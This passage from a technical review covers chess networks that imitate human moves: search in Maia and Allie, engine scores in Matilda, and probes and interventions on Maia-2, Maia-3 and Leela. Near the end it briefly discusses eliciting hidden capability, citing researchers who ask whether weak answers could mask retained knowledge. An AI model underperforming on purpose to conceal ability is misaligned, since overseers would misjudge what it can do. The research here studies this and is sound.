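For given values, Grill and colleagues derive the best compromise exactly:

$$\pi(m) = \frac{\lambda\,p(m)}{\alpha - Q(m)}$$

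where $\alpha$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the capture and the quiet move again, with policy probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and values fixed at 0 and 0.2. With a penalty weight of 1, $\alpha$ is 1.09, and the result is 0.6/1.09 = 0.55 for the capture and 0.4/0.89 = 0.45 for the quiet move. With a penalty weight of 0.1, $\alpha$ is about 0.2525, and the result is 0.24 for the capture and 0.76 for the quiet move. The predicted move has changed, although the policy and the values are the same.

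With two legal moves, the less popular move overtakes the favourite when its advantage in value exceeds $2\lambda$ times the gap between their policy probabilities, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. At a weight of 0.5, a 60/40 policy requires an advantage of 0.2, while a 90/10 policy requires 0.8, a large share of the range from −1 to 1. A search with a moderate penalty therefore mostly changes predictions where the policy gave the leading moves similar probabilities. This helps explain how search can make predictions more human, because the policy is a weak guide in those positions and even a little information from calculation may improve the guess.

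The interpretation is only a rough guide for small searches. If the ideal distribution stays fixed during the search, the visit shares differ from it by at most $(n-1)/(n+N)$. With 30 legal moves, this limit is 0.03 after 1,000 playouts, but 0.36 after 50 and 0.73 after 10. Visit counts are whole numbers, so ten playouts can represent only a limited set of distributions, and a good move found late gets few visits. Grill and colleagues found that calculating the compromise directly, instead of using visit counts, improved AlphaZero's method most when playouts were scarce. They tested this on Atari games and simulated movement tasks, not on predicting human moves.

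### Fifty playouts on Maia

Jacob and colleagues varied the prior weight and kept the number of playouts at 50. Each network predicted the moves of players in its own rating band, with exclusions similar to those in the 2020 test. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

| Network | No search | Prior weight 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
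| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

At the best setting, search raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points at 1100, 0.5 at 1500 and 1.1 at 1900. The standard error of each figure is about 0.1, so the gain at 1100 is barely distinguishable from chance, while the gain at 1900 is clear. A prior weight of 0.5 lowered accuracy for all three networks, by 3.7, 2.3 and 0.8 points. Search could depart further from the policy before accuracy fell when the players being imitated were stronger.

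Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. Search also helped most when a network predicted players rated above its own band. So some of the moves that search adds to Maia 1100 must be ones that players learn as they improve beyond 1100. The same method raised accuracy at predicting professional Go players' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%.

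These figures cover only the top move, but the probabilities also improved. When Jacob and colleagues adjusted the search results with a method based on the work of Grill and colleagues, the cross-entropy loss on human moves fell in both chess and Go. They also report that accuracy improves further at longer time controls, as expected if search imitates calculation that people have time to do.

To test strength, Maia 1900 with search played 1,000 games against Maia 1900 without it at each prior weight, and both versions sampled their moves. Most settings improved both human move prediction and game results, and some won more than 90% of the games while still predicting human moves better. Under the Elo formula, a 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, which is more than the roughly 300 points by which maia9 trails the players it imitates in blitz.

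The comparison isn't quite fair, because a program can gain more against a copy of itself than against other opponents by repeatedly exploiting the mistakes it has learned to avoid. Jacob and colleagues did not test the program against people. But unless its lead is much smaller against humans, a well-chosen prior weight should close most of the gap at 1900.

### Why the 2020 test may have failed

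McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the same networks and similar test positions, and their accuracy figures without search are within about half a point of the later ones. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the search. Neither their paper nor its supplement gives the prior weight, so the explanations below are only possibilities.

The penalty formula suggests that a low prior weight is more likely than a low number of playouts to have caused the loss of human likeness. With 30 legal moves, the penalty weight is 0.079 times the prior weight after 10 playouts, 0.088 times after 50 and 0.077 times after 100. Search should therefore pull the choice of move away from the policy about equally strongly in all three cases, which fits the reported observation that additional playouts made no difference. Engine developers have reason to choose a low prior weight, since they want the search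 to overrule the policy whenever a better move is available.

The size of the loss is harder to explain. Even at a prior weight of 0.5, the loss in Jacob and colleagues' tests was only 0.8 to 3.7 points, compared with 5 to 10 in the earlier 2020 test. The larger loss would require an even lower prior weight or some other difference in the search.

One such part is the value a search assigns to moves it hasn't tried. Suppose a player is losing and every move has a true value of about −0.8, but the search counts untried moves as 0. With a prior weight of 1, a favourite with a policy probability of 50% scores −0.8 + 0.5 × 1/2 = −0.55 after the first playout has visited it, while an untried move with a probability of only 1% scores 0.01. Even after nine playouts, the favourite scores only −0.8 + 0.5 × 3/2 = −0.05, against 0.03 for the untried move. If there are at least ten legal moves, the first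 ten playouts therefore go to ten different moves, and the visit counts contain almost no information. That would ruin the predictions in losing positions where no move is a stronger favourite than this one. Further playouts should repair them, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg saw no such improvement.

The prior weight remains the better explanation, though no one can confirm it without the original settings. Running Maia again with 10 playouts at several prior weights would show whether any of them reproduces a loss of 5 to 10 points. The 2020 experiment found that search made predictions less human, but only under a single unreported configuration. The later experiment is stronger evidence about search in general because it covered five settings and found that search can make predictions more or less human, even with the same network and number of playouts.

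### More search where people think longer

Jacob and colleagues gave every move the same 50 playouts, whereas people think much longer about some moves than about others. Zhang and colleagues used Allie's prediction of human thinking time to distribute the search in a similar way. If $t(s)$ is the predicted time in seconds, the number of playouts is

$$N_{\text{sim}} = \lfloor k \cdot t(s) \rfloor$$

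where the brackets mean rounding down and $k$ is a constant. They chose $k$ so that Allie would run 50 playouts per move on average. If people averaged five seconds per move, $k$ would be 10, so that a one-second recapture would get 10 playouts and a 20-second decision would get 200. The researchers preferred this to searching until a time limit, because a faster computer would then have played better.

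By itself, the change would also have let Allie stray further from the policy on moves with more playouts, since the penalty weight falls as playouts increase. Zhang and colleagues therefore raise the prior weight in proportion to the square root of the number of playouts, which keeps the penalty weight roughly constant. More playouts then produce more reliable values without permitting a larger departure from human play. (They write the divergence the other way round, as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,p)$. In the two-move example with a penalty weight of 0.1, that would give 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0.24 and 0.76.)

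The search also needs a good value estimate, and Allie learned its estimate only from the results of human games. It predicted those results about as well as Stockfish did after examining a million positions, and sometimes better. Zhang and colleagues point out that Allie also receives the players' ratings. These matter because an extra pawn is worth less in a game between beginners, who may soon lose it again.

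Adding search raised Allie's accuracy only slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9% (each ±0.1 points). Fixed and adaptive search were about equally accurate. The improvement came from players rated 2300 and above, while for Maia the gain was already clear at 1900. A plausible reason is that Allie's much larger network already predicts many of the moves that Maia could predict only with search. The 23-million-parameter Maia-3 is still more accurate than Allie, reaching 56.6% without search.

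### How closely Allie matched its opponents

Search had a much larger effect on playing strength. Zhang and colleagues put the Maia networks and four versions of Allie on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against them over several weeks. The first version of Allie used no search and sampled its moves with its rating set to the opponent's. A greedy version played at a setting of 2500, to measure how strong the policy could be. The other two added either a fixed 50 playouts or the adaptive search. People who played Maia faced the network nearest their rating.

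The aim was to play at each opponent's level, which means scoring 50% against everyone. To measure the error, the researchers grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and used FIDE's rules to calculate each program's performance rating against each band. The skill gap is the distance between this rating and the opponents' average rating.

| Program | Mean gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
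|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy, no search | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 playouts | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Every program played too strongly against the weakest opponents, and every one except the adaptive search played too weakly against the strongest. Against 1100-rated players, Maia performed about 150 points too high, sampled Allie 34, greedy Allie 700, the fixed search 80, and the adaptive search 96. Against 2500-rated players, Maia and sampled Allie performed about 360 points too low, greedy Allie 240, and the fixed search 180, while the adaptive search performed about 30 points too high. These differences are approximate because 1100 and 2500 are round figures for groups whose real averages differ a little,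 which is probably why a few of the differences exceed the largest gap in the table.

Between the extremes of rating, Maia and sampled Allie were roughly even with their opponents up to 2100 and then fell behind. Above 2400, Maia scored 12.5% and sampled Allie 11.1%. The greedy version of Allie was far too strong for most opponents below 2100 but lost three quarters of its games against players above 2400, so removing scattered errors was not enough to reach expert strength. The adaptive search's performance rose almost linearly with its opponents' ratings.

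Search mainly corrected Allie's weakness against strong players. Against the weakest group, sampled Allie without search was closer in strength to its opponents than either version with search. This agrees with the experiments on Maia, where search gave almost no benefit at 1100. A program meant to match players of every level might do best to search less against low-rated opponents.

The adaptive search's advantage over the fixed one is less certain at most ratings than it appears from the mean gaps. If the games were spread evenly over five programs and eight groups, each estimate would rest on about 190 games and have a standard error of around 25 rating points. Even a perfectly matched program would then show a mean gap of about 20 points, so the difference between mean gaps of 49 and 80 is modest on that scale. The difference of 210 points against 2500-rated players is much larger, and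 both versions ran the same number of playouts on average. This larger difference supports the idea that extra calculation helps most in the positions where people stop to think.

In these games, the adaptive version of Allie was competitive with people in about the top half per cent of Lichess players. Zhang and colleagues describe it as having grandmaster strength because 2500 is the usual rating threshold for that title. But the title depends on FIDE ratings from tournament games, and these were Lichess blitz ratings, which are often higher.

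People also carry their calculations from one move to the next. A player rated 1998 complained that the adaptive version of Allie paused for several seconds before taking a rook. He wrote that a human who had played the preceding moves would have seen the capture coming and taken at once. Another player, rated 2004, found it odd that Allie willingly exchanged pieces when it was already a piece down, since exchanges usually make such positions easier for the opponent to win. After their games, 28.9% of survey respondents strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia, and 38.6% strongly agreed that Allie was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5% for Maia. The survey compares Allie with Maia, so it doesn't isolate the effect of search.

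### Matilda: an engine's calculation as evidence

Maia and Allie search with values they learned from human games. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, instead used a strong engine for the calculation and trained a small network to estimate how much the engine's findings help predict what a human will play.

Maia-3, in its 23-million-parameter version, first proposes its 16 most probable moves. Stockfish then searches only those moves, to a depth of 14 ply or for at most ten seconds. For each move, the small network receives Maia-3's probability and rank together with Stockfish's score, the loss compared with the best move, and Stockfish's rank. It returns a correction $\delta(m)$, which changes the prediction to

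$$p(m) = \frac{p_{\text{Maia-3}}(m)\,e^{\delta(m)}}{\sum_{m'} p_{\text{Maia-3}}(m')\,e^{\delta(m')}}$$

A correction of 0 leaves a move's weight unchanged, and a correction of 0.69 doubles it. Moves outside the top 16 receive no correction. This limit has little effect because even for players rated above 3000, the top 16 included the human's move in 99.7% of positions.

Carlson didn't retrain Maia-3, and the small network's corrections all start at 0, so Matilda initially makes the same predictions as Maia-3. Training then adjusts the corrections to lower the cross-entropy loss on human moves. A move that Stockfish ranks first therefore gains probability only to the extent that people at that level tend to find such moves. The network learns from data how much the calculation should change the predictions, whereas in the tree searches the researchers had to choose the prior weight themselves.

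The test covered 1.56 million positions from blitz and rapid games. The table gives results for the complete system, which also includes a short list of numbers describing each player's style.

| Player's rating | Reduction in loss | Accuracy of Maia-3 | Accuracy of Matilda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2599 | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| 2600–2699 | 0.9% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| 2700–2799 | 0.8% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
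| 2800–2899 | 4.7% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–2999 | 13.3% | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| 3000 and above | 22.9% | 61.1% | 68.4% |

The style information contributes little to this reduction. Without it, the reduction above 3000 is still 21.9%, meaning the typical probability of the human's move rises from about 31% to 40%. Maia-3 trained only on blitz, so it is at a disadvantage when the two are compared on rapid games. On blitz games alone, Matilda without the style information raised accuracy above 3000 from 60.1% to 66.1%.

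The sudden rise in the table at 2800 coincides with the point at which most positions first have engine scores, so the table is little evidence of whether such scores would help at 2600. Carlson supplied Stockfish's scores for all positions from 2800 upwards but, below that, only for rapid games. Rapid games made up 2.7% of the positions between 2700 and 2799, and in those the loss fell by 6.8%, compared with 0.4% in blitz. Part of that difference may come from Maia-3's lack of training on rapid games. For players rated 1000 to 2500, Matilda had no engine scores and was about as accurate as Maia-3.

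In a second experiment, Carlson isolated the engine's contribution above 2800 by training two smaller-scale versions on the same positions, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The scores lowered the loss by 2.3% at 2800–2899, 5.1% at 2900–2999 and 9.6% above 3000. The version without scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so additional games by strong players don't explain the gain. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave reductions of 2.5%, 5.1% and 6.6%. The two engines calculate in very different ways, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one engine's peculiarities.

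The steep rise with rating may have two causes. Players above 3000 probably calculate more accurately than players at 2800, and Maia-3 also predicts their moves less reliably. Its developers put all players above 2600 in a single group when they balanced the training data. In one middlegame position, raising the rating setting to 3200 cut the probability of the most likely move from 65% to 27%, a change that Carlson thinks the training data can't justify. An engine's scores could correct some of these unreliable predictions whether or not the players calculated.

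Carlson sees the clearest sign of human calculation in positions where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake, at least 100 centipawns worse than the best candidate, and the player chose Stockfish's first choice instead. The scores lowered the loss by 41% in these positions, but such positions were under 2% of those tested. Most of the total improvement came from the far more common positions where Maia-3's top prediction was sound and the player still chose Stockfish's first choice. The loss fell by 21% in those. When the player chose something else, the scores made the predictions about 4% worse. The network had thus learned mainly that very strong players often choose the engine's move. Calculation, good judgement, or moves memorized from studying with engines could each explain this.

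Cheating would also explain the gain. Accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or penalized for breaking its rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the data above a rating of 3000 before Carlson removed them. Some undetected cheaters may remain, and their moves would make humans look more like engines than they are. But the predictions improved for 91% of the 105 players in the top group, so the gain wasn't confined to a few accounts.

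Go provides better evidence against cheating and memorized engine moves as explanations. Carlson repeated the paired experiment with KataGo, a Go engine that also has a network trained to imitate humans. Search scores lowered the loss by 1.8% on professional games from 2014 and 2015, when professionals had no superhuman programs to study with or copy from, and by 2.2% on games from 2025, a difference within the margin of error. The scores made practically no difference for strong amateurs. The effects are smaller than in chess, and the Go networks trained on far fewer positions.

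Carlson also tested whether search is equally useful in every position. A simple formula predicted where Stockfish's scores would help most, using the shape of Maia-3's policy, the rating, the clock and the stage of the game. Searching only the positions it selected kept 82% of the improvement with half the computation, while choosing positions at random kept 51%. Allie's adaptive search uses predicted thinking time for the same purpose.

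## What a network set to a low rating still knows

Search makes a network stronger by adding calculation from outside. Raising the rating setting also improves the moves, but it adds no calculation and changes none of the network's parameters. The bad moves at a low setting therefore have two possible explanations. The network may lack knowledge at that setting because it no longer computes the facts about the position that a good move depends on. Or it may still compute those facts but give them less weight when it scores the moves.

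Human players can make the same mistake for different reasons. A beginner might not notice that his knight is under attack, or he might notice and push a pawn anyway because he is busy with his own attack. The game record looks the same in both cases.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between the two explanations in Maia-2. Maia-2 uses the same parameters for all 11 rating categories, so any difference in its predictions for the same position must come from the rating setting.

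### Positions where the rating decides the move

Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 at every rating setting on Lichess positions that came with Stockfish evaluations, always giving both players the same rating. They kept a position if the predicted move was wrong at low settings and was the best move at every setting above some rating. About 2.28 million positions qualified. The dataset contains only the 1,147,280 of these in which the move predicted at the lowest setting was a blunder.

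This selection produces a clear contrast, but it guarantees that Maia-2 is wrong in every position at the setting for players below 1100 and right in every position at the setting for 2000 and above. Its 14.4% accuracy in the band below 1200 is an average of two settings. The lower setting must score zero, so Maia-2 is right about 29% of the time at the setting for 1100 to 1199. These figures don't describe ordinary games, where changing the rating often doesn't change the predicted move.

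### Reading 172 facts about the board

To test whether the network loses knowledge at low settings, Jiao and colleagues wrote rules that detect 172 concepts in a position. Most concern a single square, such as whether an enemy piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, open files and danger to the king or queen. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the move chosen at the high setting addressed at least one concept that the move chosen at the low setting neglected.

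The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that detect whether a position contains a particular concept from the network's internal activations. Each probe classified positions using a weighted sum of 1,024 activations. Half the examples contained the concept, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each setting in each of Maia-2's two attention blocks, 3,784 in all.

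Average probe accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across rating settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes tested at settings other than the one they were trained on averaged about 95.5%. Those trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% on activations from the lowest. The rating therefore shifts the activations a little, but the facts can still be decoded in almost the same way.

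Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The attention blocks start from the same features at every rating setting and add their results to those features instead of replacing them, so any information the convolutional layers have computed should remain unless later additions obscure it. Probing the features before the first attention block would show how many of the 172 concepts are already present.

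A probe can also detect a fact in a network's activations even if that fact doesn't affect the move. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) gives an example from a 270-million-parameter chess network that plays without search. A probe detected pinned pieces well, and shifting the activations along the direction associated with pins changed the network's evaluations. But an equal shift along a comparison direction, which represented only a king and a long-range piece being in line, changed them more. The recommended move rarely changed. Probes alone therefore can't establish that Maia-2 has knowledge it could use at a low setting.

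### Getting the better move out of a low setting

Jiao and colleagues next tried to obtain the better moves by changing as little of the network as possible. In one experiment they retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each move:

$$\text{scores} = W_c\,\mathbf{z}_e(s) + \mathbf{b}_c$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_e(s)$ is the list of 1,024 activations for position $s$ at rating setting $e$. The weights $W_c$ determine how each activation affects each move's score, and $\mathbf{b}_c$ adds a fixed amount to each move's score in every position. The subscript $c$ stands for a concept, because the researchers trained a separate output layer for each one. The output layer holds 8.2% of Maia-2's parameters, and the rest stayed frozen during this training.

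A position counted towards a concept only if the concept was present, the best move addressed it, and the move Maia-2 predicted at its lowest setting was a blunder that failed to address it. Of the 172 concepts, 71 had at least 500 such positions. The training target was always the best move, which Maia-2 already predicted at its top setting.

In another experiment, the researchers amplified features inside the network without changing its parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activations with a small number of active features out of a possible 16,384. For each concept, they found the features whose activity best indicated that it was present and multiplied up to 20 of them by a factor between 2 and 20. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The table shows how often each version predicted the best move in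 positions held back from training.

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

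Retraining the output layer nearly closed the gap between low and high rating settings. At settings where the original Maia-2 missed the best move, retraining also cut the blunder rate across all predictions from 52.5% to 8.0% and the average loss from 225 to 62 centipawns.

The retrained layer might have memorized how to correct low-setting activations. To test this, Jiao and colleagues trained new output layers only on activations from the highest setting, then applied them at the other settings. Accuracy at settings below 1200 was still 80.0%. An output layer of this kind can only reweight the activations it receives, so they conclude that the information behind the better moves was already present at low settings.

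### How much the researchers supplied

That conclusion is probably right about the facts themselves, but the experiment gave the network help that a player doesn't get. A real position contains many attacked pieces, possible captures and pins, and a player has to judge which of them matters most. Jiao and colleagues sorted the positions by concept before training, so each output layer received only positions in which its own concept mattered.

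When the concept is an enemy piece on e5 with too few defenders, for example, the best move captures that piece, so nearly every training answer is a capture on e5. An output layer could do well by using the fixed amounts in $\mathbf{b}_c$ to raise the score of every move that ends on e5, regardless of the rest of the position. The original weights would still have to determine which piece makes the capture, but the layer would no longer need to detect that the capture was more urgent than anything else.

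A fixed preference of this kind would work equally well at every setting, so it would also explain why layers trained only at the highest setting succeeded at the lowest. Jiao and colleagues also tested each layer on positions belonging to other concepts. From the 1200–1399 band upwards, the retrained layers did worse on these positions, on average, than the original Maia-2. The researchers take this as evidence that each layer recovered the use of a specific concept rather than improving the network's play in general. But a layer that had only learned to prefer captures on e5 would also do worse on other concepts.

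Retraining only $\mathbf{b}_c$ would help decide between these readings. If accuracy still came close to 80%, most of the improvement would come from the sorting. A single output layer trained on all the positions together would be a better test of unused knowledge, since it would have to detect which concept mattered.

The amplified features are less open to this objection. Multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero, so the method mostly strengthens information the network already represents in that position. The gain over random features, 42.7% against 16.3%, is good evidence that this information can change the move when it has more weight. Amplification raised the probes' accuracy by only 0.86 percentage points on average, so it did not improve the moves by making the concepts much easier to detect. But here too the researchers chose which concept to amplify, and more than half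 of the low-setting predictions remained wrong.

All 172 concepts also describe the board as it stands. They include a knight fork that already exists, but not a sacrifice that leads to a fork two moves later. Jiao and colleagues chose such concepts because a program can label them without searching, and left planning over several moves to future work. A low setting might therefore preserve the network's knowledge of every attacked piece and pin while weakening any look-ahead it has learned. Testing this would require evidence on future moves.

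### Where the setting takes effect

Retraining the output layer shows that better moves can be recovered there, but the low setting must make them worse earlier, in Maia-2's attention blocks, where the ratings act. Jiao and colleagues also make this point, and they don't claim that unused knowledge is the only mechanism.

Maia-3 also shows changes well before the output. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, kept its parameters fixed and varied the rating setting from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. The version he studied has eight layers with 16 attention heads each, a head being a unit that moves information between squares. At each setting he removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. If $M_\ell$ is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth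 of the heads that matter is

$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,M_\ell}{\sum_\ell M_\ell}$$

If heads in layers 2 and 6 matter equally, $D$ is 4. If those in layer 6 matter three times as much as those in layer 2, $D$ rises to 5.

Litman started with moves that fork the king and queen, using only positions where the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every setting. Between the 700 and 2500 settings, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, increasing at each of the 18 steps. Maia-3 thus arrives at the same move in a somewhat different way at a high setting, with later heads contributing more.

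The shift also occurred for blunders that left a piece to be taken. Their depth rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though these moves became less probable as the rating rose. This makes it unlikely that Litman was just measuring the network's growing confidence in a move. Greater depth also doesn't have to mean calculating further ahead, since the shift was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one.

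These results are compatible with those for Maia-2, because a network can retain facts about the board and still process them differently. But they are evidence against the idea that the network works out an expert's full answer and swaps in a worse move at the very end. Something closer to that does happen in Leela, which has no rating setting. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports puzzles whose solutions appeared in Leela's middle layers but disappeared from its final output. Steering the network away from safe moves recovered 71.7% of them.

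### A network that estimates the rating itself

Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive the rating as an input. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studied two transformers that have to infer it. They have 25 and 50 million parameters and were trained on 16 million Lichess games written as text. Like ChessFormer, they predict one character at a time and receive neither the board nor the players' ratings. Estimating the players' skill should still improve their predictions, because weak and strong players continue the same game differently.

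Karvonen first trained probes to estimate White's rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. The probes' average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for probes on a network with random parameters. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe would have a fairly small error. He then switched to the easier task of distinguishing players below 1550 from players above 2050. The probes were correct 90.5% of the time for the larger network and 88.6% for the smaller one, compared with about 70% for networks with random parameters.

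These figures show that the activations contain information about skill, but perhaps only indirectly. In an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen pointed out that the probe might be detecting another feature that correlates with skill, such as the choice of opening. He had to change the information in the activations to find out whether it affected the moves.

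He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. The difference, a list of 512 numbers, is a skill vector $\mathbf{v}$. Adding it to the activations $\mathbf{x}$ in several layers should push the network towards stronger play, and subtracting it towards weaker play:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

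The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. When it was too large, the networks produced random characters, so Karvonen used values that kept more than 98% of their moves legal. The networks played 5,000 games under each condition against Stockfish's weakest level, which he estimates at about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. In the table, a draw counts as half a win.

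| Network and start | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The larger network won far fewer games when they began with 20 random moves. Adding the skill vector raised its score in these games from 16.7% to 43.2%, or about 230 rating points by the Elo formula, so at least part of the drop did not come from an inability to play unfamiliar positions. Karvonen's explanation is that people who open that way are probably beginners, so a good predictor continues with beginners' moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, which fits this explanation, although a probe trained on normal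 games may be unreliable in such strange ones.

The vector restored only about half of the performance lost to the random start. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen writes that he can't tell whether the networks really handle such positions poorly or a less crude intervention would restore more.

In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the larger network's rating by only a little over 20 points. Karvonen reported the best of the settings he tried, so even this figure may be slightly too high. He suggests that the network had little room to improve because the average game in the training data was at a level of 1690, above the network's own strength. Subtracting the vector had a much larger effect, but that is weaker evidence about skill because many kinds of damage make a network play worse. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would have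 been a useful comparison.

The gain from random starts is, in one respect, more convincing evidence of unused knowledge than the retrained output layers of Maia-2. Karvonen measured the results of whole games and added the same vector at every point in every game, so the procedure gave the network no information about which piece or threat mattered in a given position.

Karvonen also showed that his networks use their internal picture of the board. He removed a piece from the activations without changing the text of the game, then checked whether the next moves were legal on the altered board. In the larger network, the share of legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, later made similar edits to the activations of a chess transformer. They found that edits should shrink exponentially as the input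 gets longer to keep the output valid. Their work supports the general method, but the evidence for the skill vector still appears to come from Karvonen's own experiments.

### Judging ability from play

Someone who saw Maia-2 only at its lowest setting would underestimate it, as raising the rating shows. The experiments show that interventions can also recover better moves while the setting stays low. Jiao and colleagues recommend testing an AI system's capabilities under varied conditions, including different instructions and roles for a language model, and checking whether limited interventions bring out stronger performance. They caution that their results don't show that language models work like Maia-2, or that weak answers are deliberate concealment.

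Maia-2 can predict a beginner's mistake while its activations still contain the fact the beginner overlooked. This doesn't matter in a practice partner, but it means a teacher using the network as a simulated student couldn't tell from its activations what the beginner knows. Maia-2 needs such facts because the same network also predicts stronger players' moves. Maia 1100 was trained separately and doesn't have to predict those moves, so it might lack some of this knowledge.

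None of the results for Maia-2 shows ability above its highest setting. Jiao and colleagues included only positions that the network already solves at that setting, and the retrained output layers learned to give those answers. Testing for hidden strength above that level would require positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every setting, with Stockfish's moves as the training answers. A success would be hard to interpret, because the output layer might learn something new from those moves instead of uncovering what the network had stored. Retraining the output layer of an untrained copy on the same positions would show roughly how much the layer can learn from such training alone.

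## Whether networks trained on human moves learn to look ahead

The 172 concepts that Jiao and colleagues recovered from Maia-2 all describe the current position. To find a combination, a player also has to work out positions that haven't arisen yet. A network trained only on human moves might or might not learn to do something similar in a single evaluation of a position.

Maia-3 could miss a four-move combination because most of the people it imitates may have missed it too, or because a single evaluation of the network is too little computation to find it, whatever the training target. Networks trained on engine targets help separate these explanations, because their training labels come from a strong chess program instead of human games and so usually contain the right answer.

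### What one evaluation can do with an engine's answers

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Stockfish's evaluations in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF, a network with the Maia-3 architecture, on games that Leela had played against itself. The training target, as in AlphaZero, was the distribution of playouts from a search, in this case of about 600 positions. Monroe and colleagues compared Leela-CF with the Stockfish-trained networks and with an older convolutional network from the Leela project. All the figures below come from their tests.

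| Network | Parameters | Evaluations per move | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy | 191 million | one | 93.5% | 2374 |
| Leela-CF, value | 191 million | one per legal move | 97.2% | 2466 |
| Convolutional Leela, policy | 195 million | one | 82.1% | 2096 |
| Convolutional Leela, value | 195 million | one per legal move | 92.5% | 2168 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, small | 9 million | one per legal move | 86.2% | 2044 |
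| Ruoss and colleagues, medium | 136 million | one per legal move | 92.7% | 2257 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, large | 270 million | one per legal move | 94.2% | 2299 |

The test used 10,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one clearly winning line. Only the policy rows show results from a single evaluation, because the other programs evaluate every legal move separately. A policy network trained on engine moves can therefore solve more than nine in ten puzzles with one evaluation. The solutions are short, usually two moves by the player and sometimes three, so the result provides little evidence about longer calculations.

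The tournament Elo of 2374 comes from games played only between programs and is not a Lichess rating. Monroe and colleagues played 200 games between each pair of programs and fixed the scale by giving the largest Stockfish-trained network the rating its developers had reported. Sandmann and colleagues measured an earlier Leela transformer, with 109 million parameters, on both kinds of scale. Its policy reached 2268 in a similar tournament, but 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid as a bot on Lichess. Both Lichess ratings are still more than 400 points above those of maia9, the strongest Maia bot, at the same speeds.

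The models in these comparisons differ in size as well as training target. Leela-CF has 191 million parameters in 15 layers, while the largest Maia-3 has 79 million in eight. Monroe and colleagues report no puzzle score or tournament Elo for Maia-3, so they never compared the two targets under the same conditions.

They came close, however, with one of their smaller networks, which has 4 million parameters and learned from Leela's games. Like the 5-million-parameter Maia-3, it has eight layers and represents each square with 256 numbers. It solved 64.2% of the puzzles. Running the small Maia-3 on the same puzzles, at a high rating setting, would give a fairly good estimate of how much puzzle-solving ability a network loses by learning from human moves instead. Leela-CF solved 93.5%, so size and length of training also make a large difference when the target stays the same.

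### Future moves inside Leela

A network could solve many puzzles by recognizing familiar patterns, without representing any later move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela's 109-million-parameter transformer represents later moves when run without tree search. Like Maia-3, the transformer has one token for each square of the board.

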